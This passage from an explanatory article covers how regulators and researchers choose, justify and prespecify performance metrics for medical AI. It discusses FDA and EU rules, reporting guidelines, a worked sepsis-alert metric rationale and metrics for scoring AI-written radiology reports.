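3. Assess the risk, which depends on how far the decision rests on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be.
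4. Write a plan for showing that the model's output is credible.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for its context of use.

One of the FDA's examples involves a drug with a life-threatening side effect. A model sorts trial participants into a high-risk group, whom staff monitor in hospital for 24 hours after a dose, and a low-risk group, who go home. Nothing else informs the decision and a mistake could kill someone, so the model risk is high and the evidence for the model has to be strong. If the model proves inadequate at step 7, the company can add other evidence so that less depends on the model, strengthen the testing, add safeguards, change the model or abandon it.

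The company turns to metrics at step 4, after defining the question and assessing the risk. The FDA lists sensitivity, predictive values and F1 among its examples, but doesn't say which metric suits which question. F1 later failed both of Van Calster and colleagues' tests, so a company shouldn't assume the FDA endorses every metric it lists.

More than 100 organisations and individuals commented on the draft and told the FDA they needed further guidance, according to Medtech Insight's *Guidance Feedback Highlights Outstanding Questions In AI Development*. The guidance was still a draft in late August 2026, when the law firm Covington described it as one in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

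### From the 2024 committee to the 2026 discussion paper

Generative AI devices are harder to evaluate because people can ask them almost anything and the same question can get different answers. The FDA raised this problem with its new Digital Health Advisory Committee in November 2024. According to the minutes, *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), FDA staff asked which performance metrics would be most informative and gave examples such as perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts text.

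The committee's members generally agreed that metrics should depend on intended use, such as sensitivity and specificity for a diagnostic device, and they didn't pick a single metric. They also wanted to see how often a device makes errors or invents information, how severe the errors are, and how much the results vary when a test is repeated. Pranav Rajpurkar, who develops metrics for AI-written radiology reports, told them that standard text-comparison scores fail to capture medical context. For example, "evidence of pneumonia" and "no evidence of pneumonia" share almost all their words but have opposite meanings.

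In 2025 the FDA asked the public which metrics they used for AI devices and how they defined and weighted them, RAPS reported in *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices*. On 18 August 2026 the agency published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper open for public comment.

The discussion paper is neither draft nor final guidance. The FDA states that the paper doesn't propose policy changes or set expectations for the evidence in future applications, and that it leaves open whether the agency has the legal authority to do what the paper describes. A developer therefore can't cite the paper as a standard that its device meets.

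### The risk grid

The FDA's grid has two axes. The first is how independently the software acts, which ranges from giving non-directive information, to directing someone to act, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The second is how much harm could result if someone relied on a wrong output.

In the FDA examples listed by Innolitics, software that suggests hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low on the grid, while software that tells someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital is high, although both only give information. Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make advice less directive. A tool for patients may count as riskier than the same tool for doctors, because patients are less able to spot a mistake.

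The FDA would also count needless escalation as a harm. If 10 of every 1,000 users have an emergency, a chatbot that sends everyone to hospital has perfect sensitivity but sends 990 people there needlessly. Developers would need a metric that covers both errors, such as net benefit, and someone would have to decide how many needless trips are as bad as one missed emergency.

### Ten elements of benchmarking

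The FDA describes its approach to testing before a device reaches the market as competency assessment, loosely inspired by how physicians are trained and evaluated. It would begin with benchmarking, meaning non-clinical tests that developers can reuse. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the tests would apply to the finished device, since prompts, safeguards and the user interface can all change how the underlying model performs. There are ten elements, and the selection for each device would depend on its intended use and risk:

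| Group | Element | Examples of what to test |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies | Time to escalation, missed and needless escalation |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Resistance to manipulative prompts, needless refusals |
| Safety | Calibration and deferral | False confidence about disputed or outdated information |
| Clinical proficiency | Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions |
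| Clinical proficiency | Gathering and analysing information | Follow-up questions, settling on a diagnosis too soon |
| Clinical proficiency | Calculation and measurement | Doses that depend on weight or kidney function |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Suitability for people with different health literacy |
| Generalisability | Robustness and reproducibility | Repeated runs, rephrased questions |
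| Generalisability | Performance in subgroups | Dialects, accents, demographic groups |
| Agentic conduct | Planning and using tools | Human approval before irreversible actions |

The last element would apply only to agentic devices, which carry out tasks of several steps by themselves.

These are mostly qualities, and a developer still has to turn each into a number. For reproducibility, that number could be the share of questions a device answers correctly every time a test is repeated. Suppose two devices each average 95% accuracy over ten runs of the same test. The first always gets the same 5% of questions wrong, so it answers 95% of them correctly all ten times. The second has a 95% chance of getting any question right on each run, so it answers only about 60% of them correctly all ten times. Average accuracy doesn't distinguish the two, even though the first device's failures are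 easier to find and fix.

### Five forms of clinical confirmation

Because a benchmark may not predict how a device performs in a clinic, the FDA would add clinical confirmation. Innolitics lists five forms, in order of increasing rigour and exposure of patients:

1. **Retrospective evaluation:** the developer runs the device on real inputs from past patients.
2. **Shadow deployment:** the device runs in a working clinic, but its outputs don't affect care.
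3. **Standardised patient interactions:** trained actors play patients.
4. **Clinician adjudication:** clinicians judge how the device handled real cases.
5. **Prospective study:** researchers follow new patients, sometimes in a randomised trial.

The FDA doesn't expect every device to need a prospective study. Wilson Sonsini reports that for some devices, the evaluation may need to measure how well the clinician and the AI work together. Shadow deployment can't measure this if clinicians never see the outputs, so an evaluation that uses only low-risk methods could miss clinicians trusting the device too much.

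Some outputs, such as a treatment plan, have no single right answer. The FDA suggests comparing a device that produces them with either the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or a median clinician in practice. The choice could decide whether the device passes. If a panel handles 95% of cases acceptably and a median clinician handles 85%, a device that handles 90% passes only when compared with the median clinician.

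### Acceptance criteria, adjudicators and benchmark validity

According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), developers would fix the scope of testing, the methods, the scoring rubrics, the expert adjudicators and the acceptance criteria in advance. This stops a developer from loosening the criteria after seeing the results, but the criteria can still be set at the wrong level, as a Delphi panel's cut-off can. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) argues that acceptance criteria should follow from a device's design requirements, and that the FDA never discusses how to write those requirements for a device whose outputs vary. Lenz suggests that this question should arguably come before any discussion of risk or testing.

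The adjudicators who score outputs would have to be independent of the developers of both the device and the underlying model. The FDA adds that this would apply even if the adjudicator were a language model. Innolitics takes this to mean that the agency would accept automated judges, but the firm has lobbied for them since 2024 and sells help with building them. An independent judge can still be inaccurate, so its accuracy needs separate evidence.

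Question 10 of the paper's 26 concerns the validity of the benchmarks. The FDA names contamination, saturation and lack of representativeness as problems with public benchmarks.

Contamination means test questions have leaked into a model's training data. If a model has memorised the answers to 300 of 1,000 questions and gets 80% of the rest right, it scores 86%, which overstates its ability on new questions. Saturation means nearly every device scores near the maximum. On 1,000 questions, a score of 98% has a margin of error of almost one percentage point, so the test can't distinguish that device from one scoring 98.5%. An unrepresentative benchmark may have too few of the kinds of patients or problems the device will be used on.

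### What the commenters disagreed about

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that they came from patients, healthcare providers and device firms. Many people, including the AMA, which represents American doctors, want "risk-based" rules, but that phrase leaves most of the difficult choices open.

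One dispute is over competency. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports the two-axis grid in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), but wants tests of specific tasks, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care, instead of claims about general competence. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question whether the FDA has authority over devices that can do a doctor's job.

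The Chamber and the FDA disagree less than they appear to, because the FDA would already choose benchmarking elements to fit each device's intended use. But nobody can test an open-ended device on every task, so evaluators have to infer how it performs on some tasks from its results on others. The Chamber has a stronger case for requesting objective criteria and worked examples for placing devices on the grid, because without them two developers could place similar devices differently and face different demands for evidence. The Chamber also opposes treating tools for patients as riskier by default.

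Another dispute is over who should write the tests and who should be responsible for the results. The Chamber wants the FDA to develop evaluation standards with industry and standards bodies. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want developers to be responsible for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate their own tools. The 2024 committee had instead stressed that manufacturers, health systems and clinicians share responsibility.

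The FDA is considering whether independent third parties could hold test data, run some of the assessment or act as adjudicators, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). RAPS's *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach* covers earlier comments in which AdvaMed, a trade group for device makers, objected that outside laboratories might not understand a product's context well enough to evaluate it properly. That is a fair concern about adjudicators who don't know the clinical setting, but a weaker argument against letting an outsider hold the test data, which would make contamination less likely.

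People also disagree about when evidence should be required. The FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this trade, arguing that a study before launch tests one version of a model at one moment, while monitoring catches failures nobody could have predicted. Lenz points out that the FDA has suggested such trades for other devices but has been reluctant to make them. Healthcare Dive reports that AdvaMed opposed universal monitoring rules in its comments on the 2025 request. Monitoring would also use thresholds set before launch as its baseline, so a badly chosen metric could keep giving reassuring results for years.

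Guidance may be a long way off. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the paper will inform future guidance, but Covington notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and issued key guidance only years after a 2021 action plan. In the meantime, the agency developed policy through decisions on individual products. If that happens again, the answers developers get to their pre-submissions will matter more than the discussion paper.

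### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to declare a high-risk system's "levels of accuracy and the relevant accuracy metrics" in its instructions. The Act doesn't prescribe the metrics or an accuracy level, but it requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. High-risk systems include AI medical devices that need assessment by a notified body and systems for triaging emergency patients.

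The Act's original timetable applied these duties to triage systems from 2 August 2026 and to medical devices from 2 August 2027. The digital omnibus, a package of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, moves those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Under a separate Commission proposal from December 2025, Article 15 would no longer apply directly to medical devices, which would leave such requirements to EU device law.

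The delay is partly because the harmonised standards are late. Developers who follow these European technical standards are presumed to comply once the Commission has listed the standards in the EU's official journal. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025, and in October 2025 they adopted emergency measures intended to make the main standards available by the end of 2026. One planned standard, on accuracy and robustness, has to cover systems as different as exam marking and tumour detection, so it probably won't specify how a hospital should weigh a missed cancer against a false alarm.

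A developer can also satisfy a duty to declare metrics by declaring a misleading one. Under Article 15 alone, the makers of the melanoma app could declare 99.8% accuracy if the figure were true and they could defend it as relevant. The duty guards against this only if someone with the authority to object understands why accuracy is a poor metric for a rare disease.

### Should a regulator help choose a metric it will later judge?

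The main reason to ask regulators early is that a rejected metric can be very expensive to replace. A developer who learns after a two-year study that the FDA wanted a different reference standard may have to run the study again. If only the formula is wrong, the developer may be able to recalculate the score from the same data, but a metric chosen after seeing the results lacks the benefit of prespecification.

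Some evidence from medicines suggests that regulators' advice helps. *Factors associated with success of market authorisation applications for pharmaceutical drugs submitted to the European Medicines Agency* (Regnstrom, Koenig and colleagues, 2010) examined 188 applications. Getting scientific advice made no clear difference by itself, but companies that followed the advice were much more likely to win approval than companies that got none, and companies that ignored it were less likely. Some of this may be because well-run companies both follow advice and develop better drugs. Regulators may also be more receptive to evidence they asked for.

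The approval of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab shows how this can look to the public. The FDA approved it in 2021 because it reduced amyloid plaques in the brain, although the agency's outside advisers had found the evidence of benefit to patients unconvincing. Two US House committees later counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantial email exchanges between the FDA and the manufacturer in one year, and criticised them for writing a briefing document together. The FDA's own review found the contacts appropriate. Even if it was right, the agency had made it hard for the public to tell whether it was judging the evidence or defending its earlier work.

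The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies, examined the same problem at the EMA and suggested in 2019 that, as far as possible, the experts who advise a company should not later lead the evaluation of its medicine. This can be difficult because few people understand both a disease and the measures used in it, and even fewer specialize in metrics for AI. Notified bodies avoid the conflict because they can't act as consultants, but a manufacturer may then not learn about a problem until the assessment.

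Early advice on metrics seems worth the risk if it leaves the regulator free to change its mind for a stated reason. It helps if the regulator explains what a metric has to show and lets the developer propose one, since it is easier to reject someone else's choice than your own. Private advice needs the most care because outsiders can't check it. Publishing the questions and answers about metrics after approval would let other experts find mistakes, much as public comments led the Metrics Reloaded consortium to add the expected cost metric.

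For the seven-person team described earlier, the best time to approach the regulator is probably after the second private rating, when the team has a written context of use and a short list of metrics with reasons, but before it finalizes the metrics or opens the final test data. A team that goes earlier will have only vague questions. If it waits until it has results, the regulator will know which answer the developer needs.

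## Recording the reason for each metric

A metric rationale is a written explanation of why a team chose a metric, including the metric's context of use, its known weaknesses and the evidence for it. The people who most need this explanation, such as a regulator or a hospital thinking of buying the model, usually weren't there when the team chose the metric.

Many published reasons are too general for these readers to dispute. *CLEAR item#39*, a guidance page for a checklist on studies that extract measurements from medical images, quotes two articles. One lists its metrics, including sensitivity and the AUROC, without giving a reason for them. The other explains that the Matthews coefficient uses all four cells of the confusion matrix and has a reputation for being well balanced when two groups differ in size. That reason would fit any study with groups of unequal size. A clinician has no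 grounds to dispute it because it leaves out what a missed case or a false alarm would do to a patient.

### What the record should contain

The record should include the exact formula, the software version, the reference standard and the unit of analysis (whether each patient, scan or day counts as one case), so that an outsider can recalculate the score. The software matters because, as Reinke and colleagues point out, there is no standard way to extract a structure's boundary, so two programs can give the same outline different scores. The record should also cover what happens when the model returns no answer.

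The record should also give an outsider enough information to argue that the team chose the wrong metric. It should include the context of use, the alternatives the team rejected and why, the situations in which the metric misleads, and the evidence that it is valid. The rejected alternatives are especially useful because a reader who prefers one can judge whether the team's objection to it was sound.

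The record should give the source of the acceptance criterion, which is the result the model has to achieve. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues recommend documenting the numbers used in an evaluation, the value judgements behind them, and how developers turned those judgements into numbers. For example, readers may assume that a weight of 1/19 for false alarms is a technical setting unless the record shows that clinicians and patients chose it.

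The team should record who agreed to the metric, and any dissent, so that readers can see whose judgement it reflects. The team should also record what would make it reconsider the metric, since a metric can become unsuitable even if the model hasn't changed.

### An entry for a sepsis alert

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Suppose a hospital wants a model that warns ward staff about sepsis up to a day ahead, and the seven-person team described earlier has chosen the main metric. The entry is invented except for the sepsis criteria.

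| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Context of use | At 8 every morning, the model estimates each adult ward patient's chance of developing sepsis in the next 24 hours. If it is 5% or more, a nurse examines the patient within an hour. The wards currently rely on a warning score based on pulse, temperature and other signs. |
| Metric | Net benefit at a 5% threshold, compared with that of the warning score at its usual cut-off |
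| Formula | (TP − FP/19) × 10,000 / number of patient-days |
| Software | The hospital's own script, version 1.3, stored with this entry |
| Unit of analysis | One patient on one day, up to the day sepsis begins. A day with no prediction counts as a day with no alert. Confidence intervals allow for several days coming from the same patient. |
| Reference standard | Sepsis-3 criteria: suspected infection plus a rise of at least 2 points in the SOFA score, which measures organ failure. Software applies the criteria to patient records, and two doctors check 300 cases. |
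| Acceptance criterion | A gain of at least 10 over the warning score, with a 95% confidence interval entirely above zero |
| Source of the criterion | Clinicians and patients would accept up to 19 unneeded examinations to catch one case early, which gives the 5% threshold. The clinicians judged that a gain below 10 would not justify retraining the wards. |
| Rejected alternative | Sensitivity per admission, because an alert on day 1 would count as a success even if sepsis began on day 9 |
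| Known failure cases | The criteria miss sepsis that no doctor suspected. The metric ignores how many hours of warning staff get. Staff already act on the warning score and may prevent some cases, so some of its correct alerts may look false, which would favour the new model. |
| Evidence of validity | Mathematics: a model can't expect to gain by reporting wrong probabilities. Expert agreement: the metric ranked six invented sets of results as the clinicians did, except for one pair. Patient outcomes: no evidence yet. |
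| Agreement | Six of seven voters in favour. One patient would accept 49 unneeded examinations per case, so the team will also report net benefit at a 2% threshold. |
| Reconsider if | The model goes into use, someone other than a nurse answers the alerts, the definition of sepsis changes, or two years pass. |
| Date | 3 March 2026, before anyone opened the final test data |

The developer had favoured sensitivity per admission because "the share of sepsis patients we warned about" is easy to explain. The statistician objected that a program raising alerts at random on 10% of days would flag 65% of patients at least once during a ten-day stay (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The same program's sensitivity per patient-day is 10%.

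The first trigger for reconsidering the metric matters because, once the model is in use, a nurse who responds to a correct alert may get the patient treated before sepsis develops. The record will then show an alert with no sepsis, which the formula counts as a false alarm. Effective alerts could therefore lower the score, so the hospital would need a different metric for monitoring.

### Fixing the choice before seeing the results

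The date shows whether the metrics, acceptance criteria and analysis were prespecified, meaning fixed before anyone saw the results. Suppose that for every 10,000 patient-days in the final test, 100 of which have sepsis, the warning score catches 50 cases and raises 600 false alarms. Its net benefit is 50 − 600/19, or 18.4. The new model catches 55 cases and raises 570 false alarms, for a net benefit of 25.0. The gain of 6.6 is below the model's target of 10.

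The developer then notices that the AUROC has risen from 0.74 to 0.81. Without a dated record, the developer could make the AUROC the focus of the article, and no reader would know that the model had failed the test the team set for it. This is called metric switching, and researchers can do something similar by changing the threshold or the unit of analysis, or by leaving out difficult cases.

Switching metrics after seeing the results can raise the chance of a false success. Suppose a new model is no better than the old one, and a developer compares them on five metrics. On each metric, the new model has a 5% chance of looking significantly better through luck. If the five results are independent, the chance that at least one looks significantly better is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

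Metrics calculated from the same patients tend to rise and fall together, which lowers the chance that at least one of them shows a significant improvement by luck. If every pair of the five metrics had a correlation of 0.5 and the errors followed a normal distribution, that chance would be about 17%, but a reader who saw only the winning metric would assume it was 5%. Reporting only the best metric also exaggerates the size of the improvement. If the true gain were zero on every metric and each estimate had a standard error of 2 percentage points, the largest of these five correlated gains would average about 1.6 points.

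A team can use several metrics safely if it decides beforehand how to combine them. If passing any one of five metrics is enough, allowing each only a 1% chance of a lucky pass keeps the overall chance at or below 5%. If the model has to pass all five, a lucky pass is less of a worry, but good models fail more often. A model with a 90% chance of passing each of five independent tests would pass all of them only 59% of the time.

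Medical trials offer some evidence that prespecification changes results. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, looked at large US government-funded trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. Of 25 published after 2000, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, 2 did. Other things changed over those years, including the standard of care, so registration may explain only part of the drop.

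Registration also does little if nobody checks it. *COMPare* (Goldacre and colleagues, 2019) checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against their registrations or protocols. The trial teams had left out 354 prespecified outcomes and added 357 new ones without saying so. A hospital or journal that receives a metric rationale would likewise have to compare it with the metrics reported.

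Prespecifying a metric doesn't make it suitable. A team that commits in advance to accuracy for a rare disease will still report a misleading number. If a team discovers a real flaw in its metric after seeing the results, it can report both the old and new metrics, with the date and reason for the change.

### Which documents require a reason

Several reporting guidelines, which are checklists of what a published article should include, cover metrics. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), which covers studies that develop or evaluate prediction models, tells researchers to specify every performance measure and explain why they chose it. It also calls for a reason for any threshold, but only in studies that develop a model, so a later study could test the model at the same threshold and comply without justifying it. Researchers who had no protocol or registration have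 to say so.

STARD-AI, a reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies that use AI, doesn't require researchers to give a reason for the measures they choose. They do have to justify their thresholds and reference standard, and to label each threshold as prespecified or exploratory. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) describes a consensus process with more than 240 participants that led to 18 new or modified items. The item on methods for estimating or comparing accuracy kept its wording from the 2015 version in the EQUATOR Network's *The STARD reporting guideline for writing diagnostic accuracy study articles*.

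A completed checklist can also have gaps. In one study's copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, the rows for sample size, error analysis, registration and protocol are blank. A reader can't tell whether the study had no protocol or the researchers skipped the row.

CONSORT-AI, for randomised trials, adds 14 items to the CONSORT 2010 checklist. CONSORT 2010 already requires prespecified outcomes and a reason for changing them after the trial starts, but not a reason for choosing them in the first place. Under one of the new items, given in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, researchers should describe any analysis of the AI's errors or explain why they did none.

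*Standardised Transparent Orthopaedic Reporting and Modelling for AI (STORM-AI)* (Oettl, Zsidai and colleagues, 2026) has the most specific requirements. It requires a justification for each metric that refers to the task and to the clinical consequences of different errors, as well as results for every prespecified metric. But the same passage describes F1 and the Matthews coefficient as particularly important for imbalanced data, which conflicts with the advice of Van Calster and colleagues. A surgeon could therefore appear to comply with STORM-AI by citing it as the reason for using F1.

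A statistical analysis plan details a trial's calculations before anyone knows which patients got which treatment. Under the international guideline ICH E9, a drug trial's protocol should name the main outcome and give the rationale for it. A model card is a short public summary of a model. When Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019, they included the question of why developers had chosen their performance measures over others.

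The EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists what it must contain, including "the appropriateness of the performance metrics for the specific AI system", accuracy for particular groups of people, and dated test reports signed by those responsible. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that neither the Act nor existing standards specify what form the justification must take, so a single sentence might be enough. Article 9 also requires developers to define metrics and thresholds before testing. *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (EUbusiness, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the EU Council approved the amendments that delay these duties.

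| Document | Reason for each metric? | Reason for the threshold? | Rule on timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | Yes | Only in studies that develop a model | State whether a protocol and registration exist |
| STARD-AI | No | Yes | Label thresholds as prespecified or exploratory |
| CONSORT-AI | Only for a change of outcome | No | Prespecify the trial's outcomes |
| STORM-AI | Yes, tied to the task and the effects of errors | Only for cut-offs that define the outcome | Report every prespecified metric |
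| Statistical analysis plan | For the main outcome, in the protocol | Varies | Finish before unblinding |
| Model card (2019 proposal) | Yes, compared with other metrics | Yes | None |
| EU AI Act | Yes, in any form | Not separately | Define metrics and thresholds before testing |

Only the model card proposal covers rejected alternatives, and none of these documents requires a record of who disagreed. A team could write one full rationale and copy parts of it into each document it needs, including the credibility plan in the FDA's draft framework for drug decisions. Annex IV documentation goes to the authorities rather than the public, so a developer that wants outside criticism would have to publish the rationale separately.

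### ROADMAP and shared names

People can't challenge a metric if they misunderstand its name. *Metrics for artificial intelligence in medicine* (*Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*, March 2026) presents a machine-readable taxonomy of 207 metrics. The taxonomy is part of ROADMAP, the Radiology Ontology of AI Datasets, Models and Projects. Most of the metrics are single numbers, such as the Brier score, and the rest are graphs or tables, such as calibration curves and the confusion matrix.

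Each entry has a definition and references, plus synonyms, a formula and the highest and lowest possible values where they apply. "Recall" and "sensitivity", for instance, both lead to the entry for the true positive rate. Logical rules link every metric to one or more of 18 performance criteria, such as calibration or image segmentation. These links allow automated completeness checks. For example, software could read the description of a model that outputs probabilities and warn the developer if none of the reported metrics is linked to calibration.

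The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), which publishes the journal, keeps the taxonomy up to date. The May 2026 version of RSNA's *Radiology Ontology of AI Datasets, Models and Projects* (2026) has more metrics and criteria, and labels in Chinese. RSNA also uses ROADMAP in a tool for writing model cards.

Shared names and formulae would reduce some of the confusion described earlier. Organisers of an imaging competition could see that two of their ranking metrics were identical, and a developer who redefined "mean average precision" would have to give the new version its own entry.

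But two teams can use the same metric name and formula and still measure different things. Sensitivity per patient-day and sensitivity per admission are both TP/(TP + FN), but the random sepsis alert gets 10% per patient-day and 65% per admission. A name also doesn't specify the threshold, the reference standard or the treatment of missing answers. ROADMAP doesn't assess whether a metric suits a particular hospital, so a card with a standardised entry for accuracy could still mislead.

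RSNA offers an AI tool that fills in a model card with information from existing documents. This saves typing, but the tool can't find the reason a team chose a metric if nobody wrote it down.

### How often researchers give reasons

Most of the available figures come from the reviews of surgical AI papers and imaging competitions described earlier, in which most papers and competitions did not properly justify their metrics. The surgical review found proper justification in 30% of papers, but it covered only 46, so the rate in similar work could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 45%. Reinke and colleagues partly blame training, which teaches students to build models but hardly teaches them to validate them. The reviews' findings may not hold for toxicology or for models that predict risk from patient records.

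It is harder to show that writing reasons down leads to better choices. The closest evidence concerns the older STARD checklist, which the journal *Radiology* made mandatory. *Has the quality of reporting improved since it became mandatory to use the Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy?* compares 39 of the journal's articles from 2015 with 27 from 2019. The share that stated objectives and hypotheses rose from 31% to 59%, and the share that explained whether patients were enrolled consecutively, at random or by convenience rose from 56% to 93%.

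The samples are small, and the rise in stated hypotheses could plausibly be as little as 5 percentage points or as much as 52. There was also no comparison journal without the rule. Even if the checklist caused the whole improvement, it made researchers report more, not necessarily choose better metrics, since a researcher can pick the AUROC out of habit and write a plausible justification afterward.

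The stronger argument for writing down the rationale is that other people can find mistakes in it. The statistician in the sepsis example could reject sensitivity per admission only because the developer had written down what would count as a success. But someone has to read the record, and long records put off both readers and writers. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists, Items, Guidelines*, a 2026 review, lists length among STARD-AI's limitations and notes that STARD-AI's effect depends on researchers, journals and regulators adopting it. A team could reasonably write a full entry only for the metrics that decide whether the model passes, and a line or two for each of the others.

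## Testing whether a metric measures what experts mean by quality

The only expert evidence in the hospital's entry for its sepsis alert was that net benefit ranked six invented sets of results almost exactly as the clinicians did. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the clinicians would give the same ranking next week, and on whether they were responding to quality or to something else.

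Reliability is the degree to which repeated scoring, or scoring by different raters, gives the same result. A reliable score can still lack construct validity, meaning that it doesn't reflect the quality it is said to measure. For example, a program that counts the words in a clinical note gives the same number every time, but few doctors would accept that number as a measure of quality.

No single test can establish construct validity, so researchers look for several kinds of evidence:

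| Check | Question | Example for a metric that scores radiology reports |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Does the metric respond to everything that matters? | Does the score fall if a report puts pneumonia in the wrong lung? |
| Agreement with related measures | Does the metric rise and fall with other measures of the same quality? | Do radiologists find fewer errors in reports with better scores? |
| Insensitivity to irrelevant features | Does the metric ignore things that shouldn't matter? | Does the score stay the same if someone rewords the report? |
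| Known answers | Does the metric rank known good outputs above known bad ones? | Does a correct report beat a blank page? |

### The ceiling on agreement with experts

Suppose radiologists rate the quality of some reports, and each rating is the report's true quality plus a random error. The reliability of the ratings is the share of their variance that comes from true quality:

reliability = variance of true quality / variance of ratings

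A perfect metric would equal the true quality. Its correlation with the ratings is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. Because the errors are random, the covariance is simply the variance of true quality, so the correlation simplifies to:

standard deviation of true quality / standard deviation of ratings = √reliability

If expert ratings have a reliability of 0.6, even a perfect metric can be expected to correlate with them at no more than √0.6, or about 0.77, so a team that required a correlation of 0.9 would reject it.

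Real metrics also have random errors, so the expected correlation is the true correlation multiplied by √(reliability of the metric × reliability of the ratings). If the true correlation is 0.8 and the reliabilities are 0.9 for the metric and 0.6 for the ratings, a team would see a correlation of about 0.59.

Averaging several raters raises the ceiling because their random errors partly cancel. The average of k raters, each with reliability r, has a reliability of kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). Three raters with a reliability of 0.6 each have a combined reliability of 0.82, which raises the ceiling to about 0.90.

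This ceiling holds only if the errors are random. If the radiologists all favour long reports and the metric does too, the correlation can exceed the ceiling even if the metric is poor. A surprisingly high correlation is therefore a reason to look for a bias that the metric and the raters share.

Reliability also depends on which reports the radiologists rate. If true quality has a variance of 60 and their rating errors have a variance of 40, reliability is 0.6. If the team then drops the worst reports and the variance of true quality falls to 20, reliability falls to 0.33, although the radiologists are just as careful as before.

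### How metrics score a radiology report

Most metrics for AI-written radiology reports compare the AI's report with one that a radiologist wrote about the same image.

The oldest metrics measure word overlap. BLEU counts the short runs of words that the two reports share, and ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order. As the earlier pneumonia example showed, two reports can share most of their words and still disagree. Reports with the same meaning can also share few words. For example, "a little fluid around the left lung" and "small left pleural effusion" have only "left" in common. BERTScore allows inexact matches by comparing numerical representations of the words' meanings.

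RadGraph F1 compares clinical content instead. *Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering* explains that a program turns each report into a graph whose nodes are clinical entities, such as a body part or a finding, and whose edges are the relations between them. The metric counts the nodes and edges that match between the graphs, calculates an F1 for each, and averages the two. If the F1 is 0.8 for entities and 0.6 for relations, the report scores 0.7.

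The program that builds the graphs makes mistakes. *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity* reports an F1 of about 0.73 to 0.82 for its program and concludes that even a perfectly faithful report would score well below 1. That is probably true of a faithful report worded differently from the reference, but an exact copy of the reference would still score 1 because the program would make the same mistakes on both.

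RadCliQ combines several metrics to predict how many errors a radiologist would find. The first version was a linear regression on BLEU and RadGraph F1. According to *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation*, a later version also includes BERTScore and a comparison based on CheXbert, a program that looks for 14 specific observations in a report.

GREEN uses a language model to find the errors. *GREEN* (2024) describes how its developers asked GPT-4 to analyse pairs of reports, one of them deliberately altered, and trained a smaller model on those analyses. The model sorts errors into six types and separates clinically significant errors from insignificant ones. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) gives the formula:

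GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + significant errors)

A report with four matched findings and one significant error therefore scores 0.8, whether the error was a missed nodule or a missed collapsed lung that could kill the patient within the hour. Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this in *CRIMSON* with a metric that weights urgent findings at 1, less urgent ones that still affect treatment at 0.5, minor ones at 0.25 and harmless ones at 0. The weights depend on the patient, so calcium in the aorta gets a weight of 0 in a 75-year-old but may matter in a 25-year-old.

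### What the comparisons with radiologists found

The usual test is ReXVal, a data set of 50 imaging studies with four candidate reports each. Six radiologists counted the errors in all 200 candidates. The candidates are real reports about other patients, not the output of an AI report writer. The data set's creators picked them because an automatic metric scored them highly.

Early comparisons favoured RadCliQ, with RadGraph F1 as the best single metric. But RadCliQ's developers had fitted its first version to those same 200 reports, so they weren't a fair test of it.

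Newer work favours metrics that use a language model to look for errors. *RadEval* (2025) found one of these, GREEN, to be the most reliable single metric for clinically significant errors. When it pooled reports about different patients, BLEU, ROUGE, BERTScore and RadGraph F1 had no significant relationship with the error counts, and CheXbert gave higher scores to reports with more errors.

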